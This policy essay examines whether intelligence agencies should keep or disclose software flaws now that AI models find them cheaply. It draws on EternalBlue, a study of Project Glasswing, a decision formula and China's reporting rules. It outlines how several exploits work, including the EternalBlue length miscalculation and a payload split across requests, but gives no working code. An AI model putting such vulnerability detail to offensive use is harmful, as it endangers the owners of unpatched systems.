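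These people all knew there was a flaw to find, and could adjust their tools until they found it. Fort and AISLE also had a commercial reason to show that a good system can make up for a weaker model. Semgrep's failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because it ran each model eight times with a simple prompt, while Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD a thousand times and let it test its ideas. A model with a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw on each run would miss it in all eight runs about 92 percent of the time. The models in these tests date from April 2026 or earlier, and a rival would now use newer ones.

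Semgrep's results are encouraging in one respect for an agency that hopes to keep a flaw to itself, because models from different developers can evidently miss different flaws. When given the whole file, the commercial model Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs but never the right OpenBSD function. Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep classed as open-source, mentioned the OpenBSD function every time and the FreeBSD function only once. Two countries that each build their own model may therefore find fewer of the same flaws than two people using the same tool.

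### How long a flaw might stay exclusive

When people did the searching, an agency could estimate the exclusive period from past rates of rediscovery. If AI does the searching, a better approach is to ask when a rival's model will be able to find the flaw and how long the rival will then take to find it. Let L be the rival's lag, the time between the agency's model becoming good enough to find the flaw and the rival's model doing so. Let S be the time the rival then spends searching, and D the time the agency itself took to find the flaw once its model was good enough. The exclusive period is

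L + S − D

Suppose the agency gets a capable model in April and finds the router flaw in July, so D is three months. If the rival is six months behind, it gets a capable model in October. If it then needs a month to search the router, it finds the flaw in November, and the agency has had the flaw to itself for four months. If the rival has no lag, it finds the flaw in May, two months before the agency, so the agency never has it to itself.

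The lag is hard to measure. In May 2026 Anthropic said it expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos soon, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Several signatories sell AI or security services, so the warning also served their interests. The APNIC researcher's workflow appeared four months after Mythos, but replicating known findings is easier than discovering them.

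Already in April, the open-weight model Qwen did better than the commercial model Opus 4.6 on one of Semgrep's two flaws and worse on the other. For a simple flaw like the router's missing length check, an agency should probably assume almost no lag between commercial and open-weight models. For a subtle flaw that only the best model can find, a lag of a few months to a year seems plausible, but this is a guess based on little evidence. A hostile government may also have better models than any it has released, or may have stolen one.

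How long a rival takes to find a flaw depends on which products it prioritizes. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects in a few months, so a government with a similar model could cover the most widely used products quickly, but it might take years to reach an obscure industrial controller. A scan can also miss a flaw. If each monthly scan of a router has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the rival will need ten months on average.

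If the lag is three to twelve months, the search takes one month and the agency adds no delay, the exclusive period is four to thirteen months. BUSBY's exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before an outsider made them public. A few months may be enough for one operation, but it is much too short for an agency that wants to stockpile flaws and use them as needed.

Having to write an exploit can delay a rival further. To attack FreeBSD, Mythos had to fit more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through an opening of about 304 bytes, so it split them across 15 requests. None of the models in Fort's test proposed this method when he described the problem. Several proposed other solutions, but he didn't check whether they worked. The jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 suggests that an agency shouldn't count on this extra delay lasting long.

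### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Discoveries by two American AI companies could show how much the searches of well-equipped rivals overlap. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Both companies' researchers made their discoveries over the preceding months, during tests of models that neither company had released. Because the mathematics itself is weak, anyone could have made the same discoveries at any time since people began using the methods.

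The companies did not disclose whether they had found the same weaknesses. "Separately" means only that each company made its own discoveries, so they could have found one weakness twice, two weaknesses in one method, or weaknesses in different methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke of a single new and valid "discovery". US agencies wrote of "discoveries", but neither wording establishes whether the companies found the same weaknesses.

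Knowing whether the companies found the same weakness would be valuable evidence about overlap. If they did, whichever found it first had it alone for at most a few months, even though experts had studied the mathematics for much longer without finding it. If they found different weaknesses, each missed one that a similar competitor found, and exclusivity may last longer than the Linux duplicates suggest. The companies are also withholding their exact discovery dates, so outsiders couldn't calculate the exclusive period even if they knew the weaknesses were the same.

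Two searchers should be more likely to find the same flaw in cryptography than in ordinary software. A few mathematical methods protect most of the internet, so researchers looking for an important weakness have few targets to choose from. Finding such a weakness is much harder than spotting a missing length check, so fewer searchers can do it, but this doesn't help against a rival with an equally strong model. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

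Three days earlier, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office had issued the US government's announcement, which did not name the companies or describe an immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The two AI companies say these methods use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

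The NSA used more alarming language in its own notice the same day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat" (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). It also told operators to remove several widely used methods that it doesn't approve for government systems, but didn't claim that anyone had broken them. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies supported a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

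The governments and companies told the public to replace the affected cryptography without revealing what was wrong with it. This gives defenders a reason to act, but rivals also learn that there is something to find. In Semgrep's tests, models did much better when told where to look. The announcement is a weaker hint, but it rules out the post-quantum standards as places to look and could persuade a rival government to spend more on searching the rest.

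### Why the overlap could stay low

An agency could still hope that the supply of flaws is practically endless, which Rescorla thought possible. Programmers keep adding new mistakes, and Stenberg notes that even bug fixes introduce some. If a product has 100,000 flaws and a rival finds 1,000 of them at random, the rival has a 1 percent chance of finding any particular one.

Curl provides some support for this. Mythos found only one flaw there in May, which was due to be announced with the release planned for late June. Before that release was ready, curl's developers had confirmed twelve flaws to announce with it, so other searchers must have found most of them. Mythos had apparently missed some of these in code it had just scanned. However, it scanned the code only once, and some of the flaws may have been in code that the developers changed afterwards.

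AISLE offers another example from FreeBSD. During one release cycle, FreeBSD's developers credited AISLE and Anthropic with three security advisories each, and AISLE says that Anthropic had not found or reported the flaws in AISLE's three. The lists didn't overlap, but they are too short to prove much. Even if FreeBSD had only 20 flaws, two random samples of three would have nothing in common about 60 percent of the time. AISLE may also have known about some of Anthropic's findings and had no reason to report them again.

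Flaws can also stay exclusive because they are hard to find. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for nearly every major online service. People had reviewed the code and fuzzing tools had fed the program millions of test files, but none of them had caught the flaw. The agency with the best model might find many flaws like this and keep them for as long as its lead lasts. But Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to exploit, which would make it of little use to an attacker.

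The flaws an agency wants are much scarcer than flaws in general. It needs flaws that it can reach from outside, that give it control of the machine, and that are in products its targets use. Its rivals want the same ones. Stenberg reports that all the vulnerabilities found in curl over the last few years have been low or medium severity, and that the last one rated high was published in October 2023. If an agency and a rival both searched curl for a serious flaw, they would be competing for very few, if any are left, however many minor ones remain.

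## What keeping a flaw costs and what disclosing it achieves

A rival can steal an exploit instead of finding the flaw on its own. Thieves stole EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for Windows, and the resulting damage ran to billions of dollars.

### EternalBlue

Windows computers share files and printers through a service called SMB. In an old version of SMB, one computer can send another a list of file attributes. Windows checked this list for faulty entries, then shortened its recorded length to leave them out. The length was a 32-bit number, but the code replaced only the lower 16 bits. If 65,373 bytes of a 65,536-byte list were valid, Windows should have recorded 65,373, but it kept the upper half of the old number and recorded 130,909. Windows had set aside only enough memory for the valid entries, so it overwrote neighbouring memory when it copied the rest. An attacker who could reach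 the service over a network could take complete control of the computer without a password.

According to the Washington Post, the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former employees told the newspaper that it brought in an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen. Microsoft postponed its February 2017 security updates without a detailed explanation and released a patch for the flaw in March.

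| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools | |
| January 2017 | They advertise a set of Windows tools | |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads | 105 |

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It used EternalBlue to get in, encrypted the victim's files and demanded a few hundred dollars in bitcoin. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, and the British health department later put the cost at £92 million. A security researcher stopped it on the first day by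 registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

NotPetya did more damage, which the White House estimated at over $10 billion in total. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread from there to multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like another ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data.

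The NSA's decision to keep the flaw caused only part of this. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many owners hadn't installed it. NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, including some with the patch. But if the NSA had reported the flaw after one year instead of five, owners would have had several years to install the patch, and far fewer machines would have been vulnerable in 2017.

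The CIA lost many of its hacking tools too. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing files about them under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had taken the files in 2016, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. An internal review found that CIA staff had shared administrator passwords, and that the agency did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks published the files about a year later. The reviewers warned that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not know. Cisco's engineers went through the published files and found a flaw in more than 300 models of the company's network switches, and they had no patch ready.

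The NSA could warn Microsoft because it noticed the theft in time, but the CIA's experience suggests that an agency cannot count on noticing. Such losses may be continuing. In spring 2026, Schneier on Security (2026) covered the possible leak of a US government tool for hacking iPhones.

### What an agency gives up by disclosing

A retained flaw is sometimes very valuable. Stuxnet, a program researchers discovered in 2010, used four Windows zero-days to help it reach the machines controlling Iran's uranium centrifuges, and it wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. If the journalists are right, these flaws helped two governments set back a nuclear programme without bombing it.

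Military uses also require flaws that nobody is using yet. An army that wants to shut down an enemy's air defences on the first day of a war has to get into the network beforehand, perhaps years beforehand, and needs a flaw that will still work when the war starts. An agency may therefore have good reason to keep an exploit that has produced no intelligence.

The value of a flaw to an agency depends on what other flaws it has. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, describes how the Israeli spyware company NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days and moved from one to the next as companies patched them. An agency with three working exploits for the same phone loses little by disclosing one, but an agency with only one loses its access. AI could make replacements easier to find. This is one reason Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and Cyber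 Command, the US military's hacking force, need access to models from every American AI company. They would need all of them because nobody knows which company's model will be best at finding flaws next year.

Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, the former intelligence agency employees who called the US process guesswork, argued in 2016 that officials also overlook how disclosing a flaw can expose past operations. Suppose the NSA used the router flaw against a foreign ministry for three years and then reported it. Anyone can see from the patch that the flaw involves user names longer than 64 bytes. If the ministry has kept recordings of its network traffic, it can search them for such names and learn when somebody broke in and from which server. It can then look for the same server in other recordings and uncover operations that had nothing to do with the router. Disclosure may therefore seriously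 harm an agency's work even if the agency has stopped using the flaw.

Aitel and Tait also thought that disclosure gives up more than it protects. The agency certainly loses its access, while the public gains only if a rival would otherwise have found and used the same flaw. This argument was reasonable when second discoveries seemed rare, but it weakens as they become more common. If somebody else is likely to report the router flaw within a year, the ministry will be able to search its recordings whatever the NSA decides, and keeping the flaw secret only delays the exposure. The argument is also weak for a flaw that the agency has never used.

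### Whether repairs will use up the supply of exploits

Agencies can replace the flaws they disclose only if there are more to find. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reports an argument by Matthew Green, a cryptography professor, that there may soon be far fewer flaws left. If technology companies use AI to search and patch their software continuously, they could remove flaws before anyone turns them into exploits. Police forces that depend on commercial hacking tools would then be competing with the software makers' own AI. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion forum, Green predicted that major software would probably be free of remotely exploitable bugs within two years.

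Others expect a similar course without giving a date. Schneier on Security predicted in September 2026 that the number of flaws found would keep rising as AI models improved, then fall as the models ran out of flaws to find. It said nobody knew how high the number would go or how fast it would fall. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) adds that AI should get better at writing secure software, so that defenders end up with the advantage.

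Several programmers on Hacker News disagreed with Green, because companies are also using AI to write much more code, and more code means more mistakes. One commenter pointed out that spies and police mostly get into phones through flaws in the operating system rather than in apps. Operating systems change more slowly, and Apple and Google have the money and staff to keep searching them. If that is right, flaws could run out first in the products that agencies most want to break into, even while the total number of flaws in the world's software grows.

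A smaller supply of flaws could make agencies keep more of the ones they find. If an agency expects to find one good iPhone flaw a year instead of ten, each is worth more and harder to replace. Green thinks governments that run out of exploits will press companies to build back doors into their products. An agency that fears it won't get them has another reason to keep the flaws it has.

The same searching also makes it riskier to wait. A flaw kept for a war in five years is of little use if Apple is likely to find it with its own model by spring. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, argues that attackers now have more reason to use an exploit quickly, before someone else finds the flaw. An agency might therefore use the exploit briefly and then disclose the flaw, since it would soon have lost the access anyway. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many exploits the agency has.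 An agency with many spare exploits can disclose one and still have others, but an agency with only one way into an important target has a strong motive to keep it, even for a few months.

### How much a disclosure repairs

Disclosure helps the hospitals only if the router's maker writes a patch and the hospitals install it. According to VulnCheck, only 9.8 percent of Project Glasswing's findings had reached the maintainers who would have to patch them after five months, so at most that share could have been patched by then as a result of Anthropic's reports.

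Companies searching their own code have also had trouble keeping up. At a Microsoft meeting in May 2026, a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" because Mythos was finding bugs faster than they could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's workplace document-sharing software. Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, all prominent in American cybersecurity, had warned of this problem in March.

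Many owners never install a patch, even after the maker has released it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which used more than a billion records of vulnerabilities detected by scanners. The figures cover flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, which owners have the best reason to fix.

| Flaws known to be under attack | 2024 | 2025 |
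|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Not fixed anywhere | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Security teams dealt with each case they reached about as quickly as before, but the number of cases rose by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million, and they reached a smaller share of them. A government that discloses more flaws adds to this workload. Sistany also points out that makers and owners tend to do the cheap repairs first. The flaws they leave until last are often mistakes in a product's basic design, which are expensive to correct and can be very useful to an attacker.

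Some machines will never get a patch. "We suck at patching," said Rob Joyce, former head of the NSA's elite hacking unit, in a speech that TechCentral.ie reported. Joyce expects large companies like Google to fix the flaws that AI finds, but he sees a great deal of old or unsupported technology, and equipment whose owners have nobody who can install an update. Patches may also have to reach an enormous number of places. PHP, the programming language at the centre of an October 2026 vulnerability alarm, powers nearly 70 percent of websites, according to Quintin (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Installing a patch can also interrupt the services it protects. In November 2026, the Canadian government warned that it might have to take some public websites offline while it applied patches, according to Wright (2026) in *Governments of Canada and the U.K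 Become the Latest Targets*.

After a patch is released, attackers study it to work out what the flaw was. This might have taken a skilled person days for a complicated program. Schneier on Security warns that AI models are now good at it too, so attackers may have an exploit as soon as the patch is out.

The Zero Day Clock, a widely quoted measure of this speed, is easy to misread. It tracks the average time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack. According to IT Brief UK, that average was almost two months in 2024, 21.5 days in 2025 and minus eight hours in July 2026. Attacks that start before publication count as negative times, so a few that began long before it can outweigh many that came later. The fall therefore reflects both faster use of published flaws and more, or longer, use of unpublished ones. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks, which are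 the great majority.

In March 2021 Microsoft patched a group of flaws in Exchange, its email server, that Chinese hackers were already using. Within days several other groups were breaking into servers whose owners had not yet installed the patch, and many left hidden programs that the patch did not remove, so they could return after it was installed. Lawfare concludes that the attackers got ahead of the defenders and that the harm fell mostly on American businesses.

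Disclosed flaws can also be stolen before anyone fixes them. Sistany argues that a software maker's list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is worth more to an attacker than the source code, because someone has already done the searching. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013. If the NSA reports the router flaw to a small company that takes a year to write a patch, the flaw may be easier to steal from the company's office network during that year than it was from the NSA.

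### Evidence from Project Glasswing

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing published in November, provides the best evidence so far on whether finding and fixing flaws with AI makes anyone safer. Mosk compared 13 large American companies and organisations that got early access to Mythos, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using it. The study covered the six months before and after the launch in April 2026.

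Mosk could not simply count disclosures before and after, because the number was rising for other reasons. He used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change among the firms with access and subtracts the change among the firms without it. His main equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that were published in a month. Access is 1 for a firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a small router maker, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed for every firm at once. β is the effect of access after these adjustments. Mosk estimated it at 0.784, and since e to the power 0.784 is about 2.19, firms with access disclosed roughly 120 percent more flaws than they otherwise would have. That is about 36 more per firm each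 month, on top of an earlier average of 29.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times the expected number, and disclosures of flaws that an outsider could exploit without a password roughly doubled. The companies' own staff found about 32 flaws per company each month, up from 4.

The comparison assumes that Chinese firms show what would have happened anyway. They are smaller and work under different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. When he used 26 large firms from other countries instead, the increase was only about 40 percent, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. That comparison had to stop in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access after that. The effect in the main comparison was also small in the first two months and grew later, so the shorter period may explain much of the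 difference between the two results.

Makers did not slow down in fixing flaws. For flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys them from researchers and passes them to the makers, Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions still passed fixes on to their users in a median of one day. These figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and published. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about the first month. The partners also included other organisations, and a company like Cloudflare can fix its own online systems without publishing anything, but a long backlog of unfixed flaws probably explains part of the gap.

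Attackers do not seem to have used the additional flaws. Before the launch, 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws came under attack within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of flaws attacked within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month across all 13 firms. If attackers use two of the 100 flaws a firm publishes, the share is 2 percent. If the firm then publishes 120 more that nobody uses, the share falls to 0.9 percent, but its customers suffer just as many attacks. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, and his counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

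These results give a government reasons both to disclose flaws and to keep them secret. They suggest that publishing many flaws does not necessarily lead to a wave of attacks, so fear of the patch gap may be a weak reason to keep an ordinary flaw secret. They also suggest that attackers had not been using most of the flaws that Mythos found, so fixing them prevented little harm in the first few months. Both conclusions rest on detected attacks, and foreign intelligence services try to avoid detection. Mosk also had no data on when customers installed the patches, and the typical flaw in his sample is probably less useful to an attacker than the ones an agency would want to keep.

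### A rule for deciding

A simple rule can show how these considerations fit together. Let V be the value to the government of using a flaw for a year, and H the harm if others use it. Let p be the chance that a hostile party rediscovers the flaw during the year, and q the chance that one steals it. Let r be the share of the harm that disclosure would avert, which is less than 1 because some owners will not install the patch. If rediscovery and theft are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance that at least one happens is p + q − pq. The government should then keep the flaw if

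V > r(p + q − pq)H

Suppose V = 10, H = 100, r = 0.6 and q = 0.03. The units could be millions of dollars, though nobody has a good way to price intelligence in dollars. A q of 3 percent corresponds to an agency losing its whole collection about once every 33 years. Two agencies lost theirs within about a year of each other, so 3 percent may be too low.

Disclosure is better once the expected harm it would avert, r(p + q − pq)H, exceeds 10. This requires p + 0.03 − 0.03p to exceed 10/60, or about 0.167, so p must be above about 14 percent a year. That threshold falls within the range of the 2017 estimates, so the better choice depends on which estimate is used. At 5.7 percent, the expected harm averted is 5.1, and keeping the flaw is clearly better. At 13.5 percent it is 9.7, nearly a tie. At 20 percent it is 13.4, and the government should disclose. If AI has pushed p to 50 percent for flaws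 like the router's, it is 30.9, and a flaw would have to be worth more than three times as much as this one to justify keeping it.

Changing the other numbers moves the point at which the answer flips.

| Change to the example | Disclose if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Few owners install patches (r = 0.3) | 31% |
| Nearly all owners install them (r = 0.9) | 8% |
| Theft is more likely (q = 0.10) | 7% |
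| The flaw is twice as valuable (V = 20) | 31% |
| The harm is six times as great (H = 600) | Any value |

The last row describes something like EternalBlue. When the possible harm is great enough, a 3 percent chance that the exploit will be stolen is enough to justify disclosure, even if nobody else would ever have found the flaw. NOBUS, at least as Hayden described it, leaves out the risk of theft because it is based on whether anyone else could find or exploit the flaw.

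If flaws became scarcer, V would rise because each remaining flaw would be worth more to the agency. The value of r would also rise, because removing a flaw would do more good. Lawfare explains that removing one flaw out of six makes a noticeable difference, while removing one out of 6,000 makes none because attackers can simply use another. If V doubles to 20 and r goes from 0.6 to 0.9, disclosure becomes the better choice when p exceeds about 20 percent instead of 14. The agency therefore has somewhat more reason to keep the flaw, unless the searching that made flaws scarce has also pushed p above 20 percent.

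The rule leaves out the harm that disclosure can do. A low r accounts for owners who stay exposed, but not for the fact that some of them would have been safe if attackers hadn't learned about the flaw from a patch. If that harm is G, the government should keep the flaw when V + G is greater than the right-hand side. With G = 3, the decision changes at 19 percent instead of 14. The exposure of past operations that worried Aitel and Tait should also be added to the left-hand side, as should the agency's option to wait and disclose later.

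The rule also leaves out other factors that favour disclosure. It counts the full V even if a bug hunter reports the flaw in February and the maker patches it in March. It treats each flaw separately, but a thief who gets into the collection takes everything, and software makers can't patch fifty serious flaws in a week. Nor does it specify whose harm counts. WannaCry did much of its damage outside the United States, including in British hospitals, and America's allies would have considered H far too low if it had covered only American losses.

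H is also the hardest number to estimate. Officials considering EternalBlue in 2012 would have had to foresee that thieves would publish it, that North Korea would build a worm around it, and that Russia would spread another through Ukrainian accounting software to a Danish shipping company's computers. An average over many flaws would not have helped much, because a very few stolen or rediscovered flaws cause nearly all the damage.

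## What rival governments do with the flaws they find

The chance that someone else will find a flaw does not account for what a rival government would do with it. If engineers in China find the router flaw, Chinese rules affect who learns of it and how soon, and the Chinese government can then use the flaw or have it fixed. The benefit to the United States of disclosing the flaw therefore depends partly on what China does.

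### China's reporting rules

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued joint rules on software flaws on 12 July 2021. According to Mok's (2021) summary, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the rules took effect on 1 September and require makers to patch flaws promptly and help customers protect themselves. Most governments would want the same, but Article 7 is unusual. It also requires makers to share every report of a flaw with the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

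Cary and Del Rosso (2023) write in *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, that this duty covers any company doing business in China. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code for exploiting it. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) adds that they may not give details to anyone overseas except the product's maker.

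English versions of the rules differ on how much else they ban. In The Record's summary, Article 4 makes it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" information on flaws, which would outlaw most security research. In the translation in The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government*, Article 4 bars people only from doing these things "illegally", so it may add little to other laws.

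If a researcher in Shanghai found the router's missing length check, Chinese rules would let her tell the maker, even an American one, but not a colleague in Berlin. If the maker does business in China, it would then have two days to tell the ministry. The two days start when the company learns of the flaw, so the deadline would presumably also apply if the NSA reported it. A US decision to disclose could therefore alert the Chinese government before any hospital had a patch.

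The authorities have punished at least one company for reporting a flaw to the software's maker but not to the ministry. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs, and reported it to the tool's developers. Regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud. Cary and Del Rosso infer that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code.

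Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still includes the two-day rule. China does not seem to have published a separate rule for flaws found by AI, and it hardly needs one if the duty to report applies however a flaw was found. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that tests AI models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, but the benchmark does not cover the reporting of flaws found by AI.

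Practice doesn't seem to have tightened either. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products, and the share published by independent issuers stayed the same. Mosk reasoned that if China had started holding back more flaws, the firms would have published fewer and the independent issuers' share would have risen. But AI may greatly increase the number of reports. The Chinese company Zhipu said its GLM-5.3 model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

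### From the industry ministry to the spies

Cary and Del Rosso traced how a report sent to the industry ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency, which does much of China's foreign hacking. The 2021 rules require the industry ministry to share what it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. CNCERT keeps its own database and gives partner organisations access to the reports. Those partners include the Beijing office of the state security ministry's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a Chinese military contractor that makes firewalls targeted by some of the NSA tools in the Shadow Brokers' cache.

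This is good evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports, because it comes from the rules themselves and from CNCERT's published lists of partners. It doesn't show how many reports they see, how quickly, or what they do with them. Cary and Del Rosso could get only limited information about the industry ministry's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number.

The state security ministry also collects flaws directly. It runs a second national database, which 151 security companies supported in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Adding up the minimums for all the companies, Cary and Del Rosso get 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The companies have promised these totals, but nobody outside has counted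 what they deliver. Many of the flaws may be minor or already known to the software's makers, so the total is not comparable with Healey's estimate that the US government kept fewer than ten zero-days a year.

The strongest evidence that the ministry has used submitted flaws for hacking predates the 2021 rules. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared when flaws appeared in the ministry's database with when they appeared elsewhere. It found that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. After Recorded Future published this finding, the ministry removed the historical data from its website, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for doing so.

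Evidence that the 2021 rules led to more attacks is much weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The groups might also have used more zero-days because they had more money or were buying more of them, or Microsoft might have become better at detecting them.

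*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states flatly that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Cary and Del Rosso rely partly on testimony from one of the commission's hearings, so their report and the commission's are not fully independent. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* more cautiously judges that China "likely" has one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

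Reports may also not be reaching the companies that could fix the flaws. CNCERT's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry was not passing reports on to the makers, though CNCERT may have been waiting for patches. An anonymous foreign company that obeyed the rules told them it received no reports about its own products in return, and that fewer reports were reaching it from China. Its account fits the fall in published flaws, but it is only one company.

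Even if Chinese spies read every report, the two-day rule gives them only zero-days that the maker already knows about. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. If a maker tells the ministry on the second day and releases a patch on the ninth, the spies have a week, plus the patch gap, to use the flaw. That is enough time for a quick break-in, but too little to save the flaw for a war in five years. A long-term stockpile has to consist of flaws the maker doesn't know about, such as those that the state security ministry collects from companies or finds itself.

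### Britain's process and Canada's

Britain decides whether to keep or disclose flaws much as the United States does. In November 2018, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the Equities Process (GCHQ, 2018). The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. The test for keeping a flaw is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the independent body that oversees British surveillance.

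In Britain, a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies assesses each flaw, and an Equity Board decides whether to disclose it. The board's chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and answers to its chief executive, who also leads a committee that can take on difficult cases, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that the agencies review each decision within twelve months. Britain therefore usually has a cyber defence official chair the meetings, while in the United States the NSA runs the secretariat.

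The American board, however, represents more of the government. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained that the British decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence community. A British official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* argued that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make things worse, because the other agencies would still look for flaws and the defenders would be less likely to see them.

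Unlike the American process, the British one also has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). In 2019 IPCO found that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far it assessed their combined risk over time, the same problem as with the fifty flaws. The inspections were voluntary until December 2022, when regulations gave them a legal basis. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists them among the duties IPCO has taken on without extra money, and its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4 percent.

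Canada publishes a process too, and Australia's signals agency has published principles. The spying and defensive sides of the Canadian agency, CSE, jointly chair the board, and the agency reviews retained flaws at least every twelve months. Officials consider which adversaries could use a flaw against Canadian networks and how much expertise that would take, which comes close to a NOBUS test. CSE can also postpone a disclosure if it doubts the maker can handle the report responsibly. That might cover a maker that must report flaws to Beijing within two days, though the framework doesn't mention the Chinese rules.

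China does not seem to have published anything comparable about how it chooses between using a flaw and fixing it.

### Disclosure as disarmament

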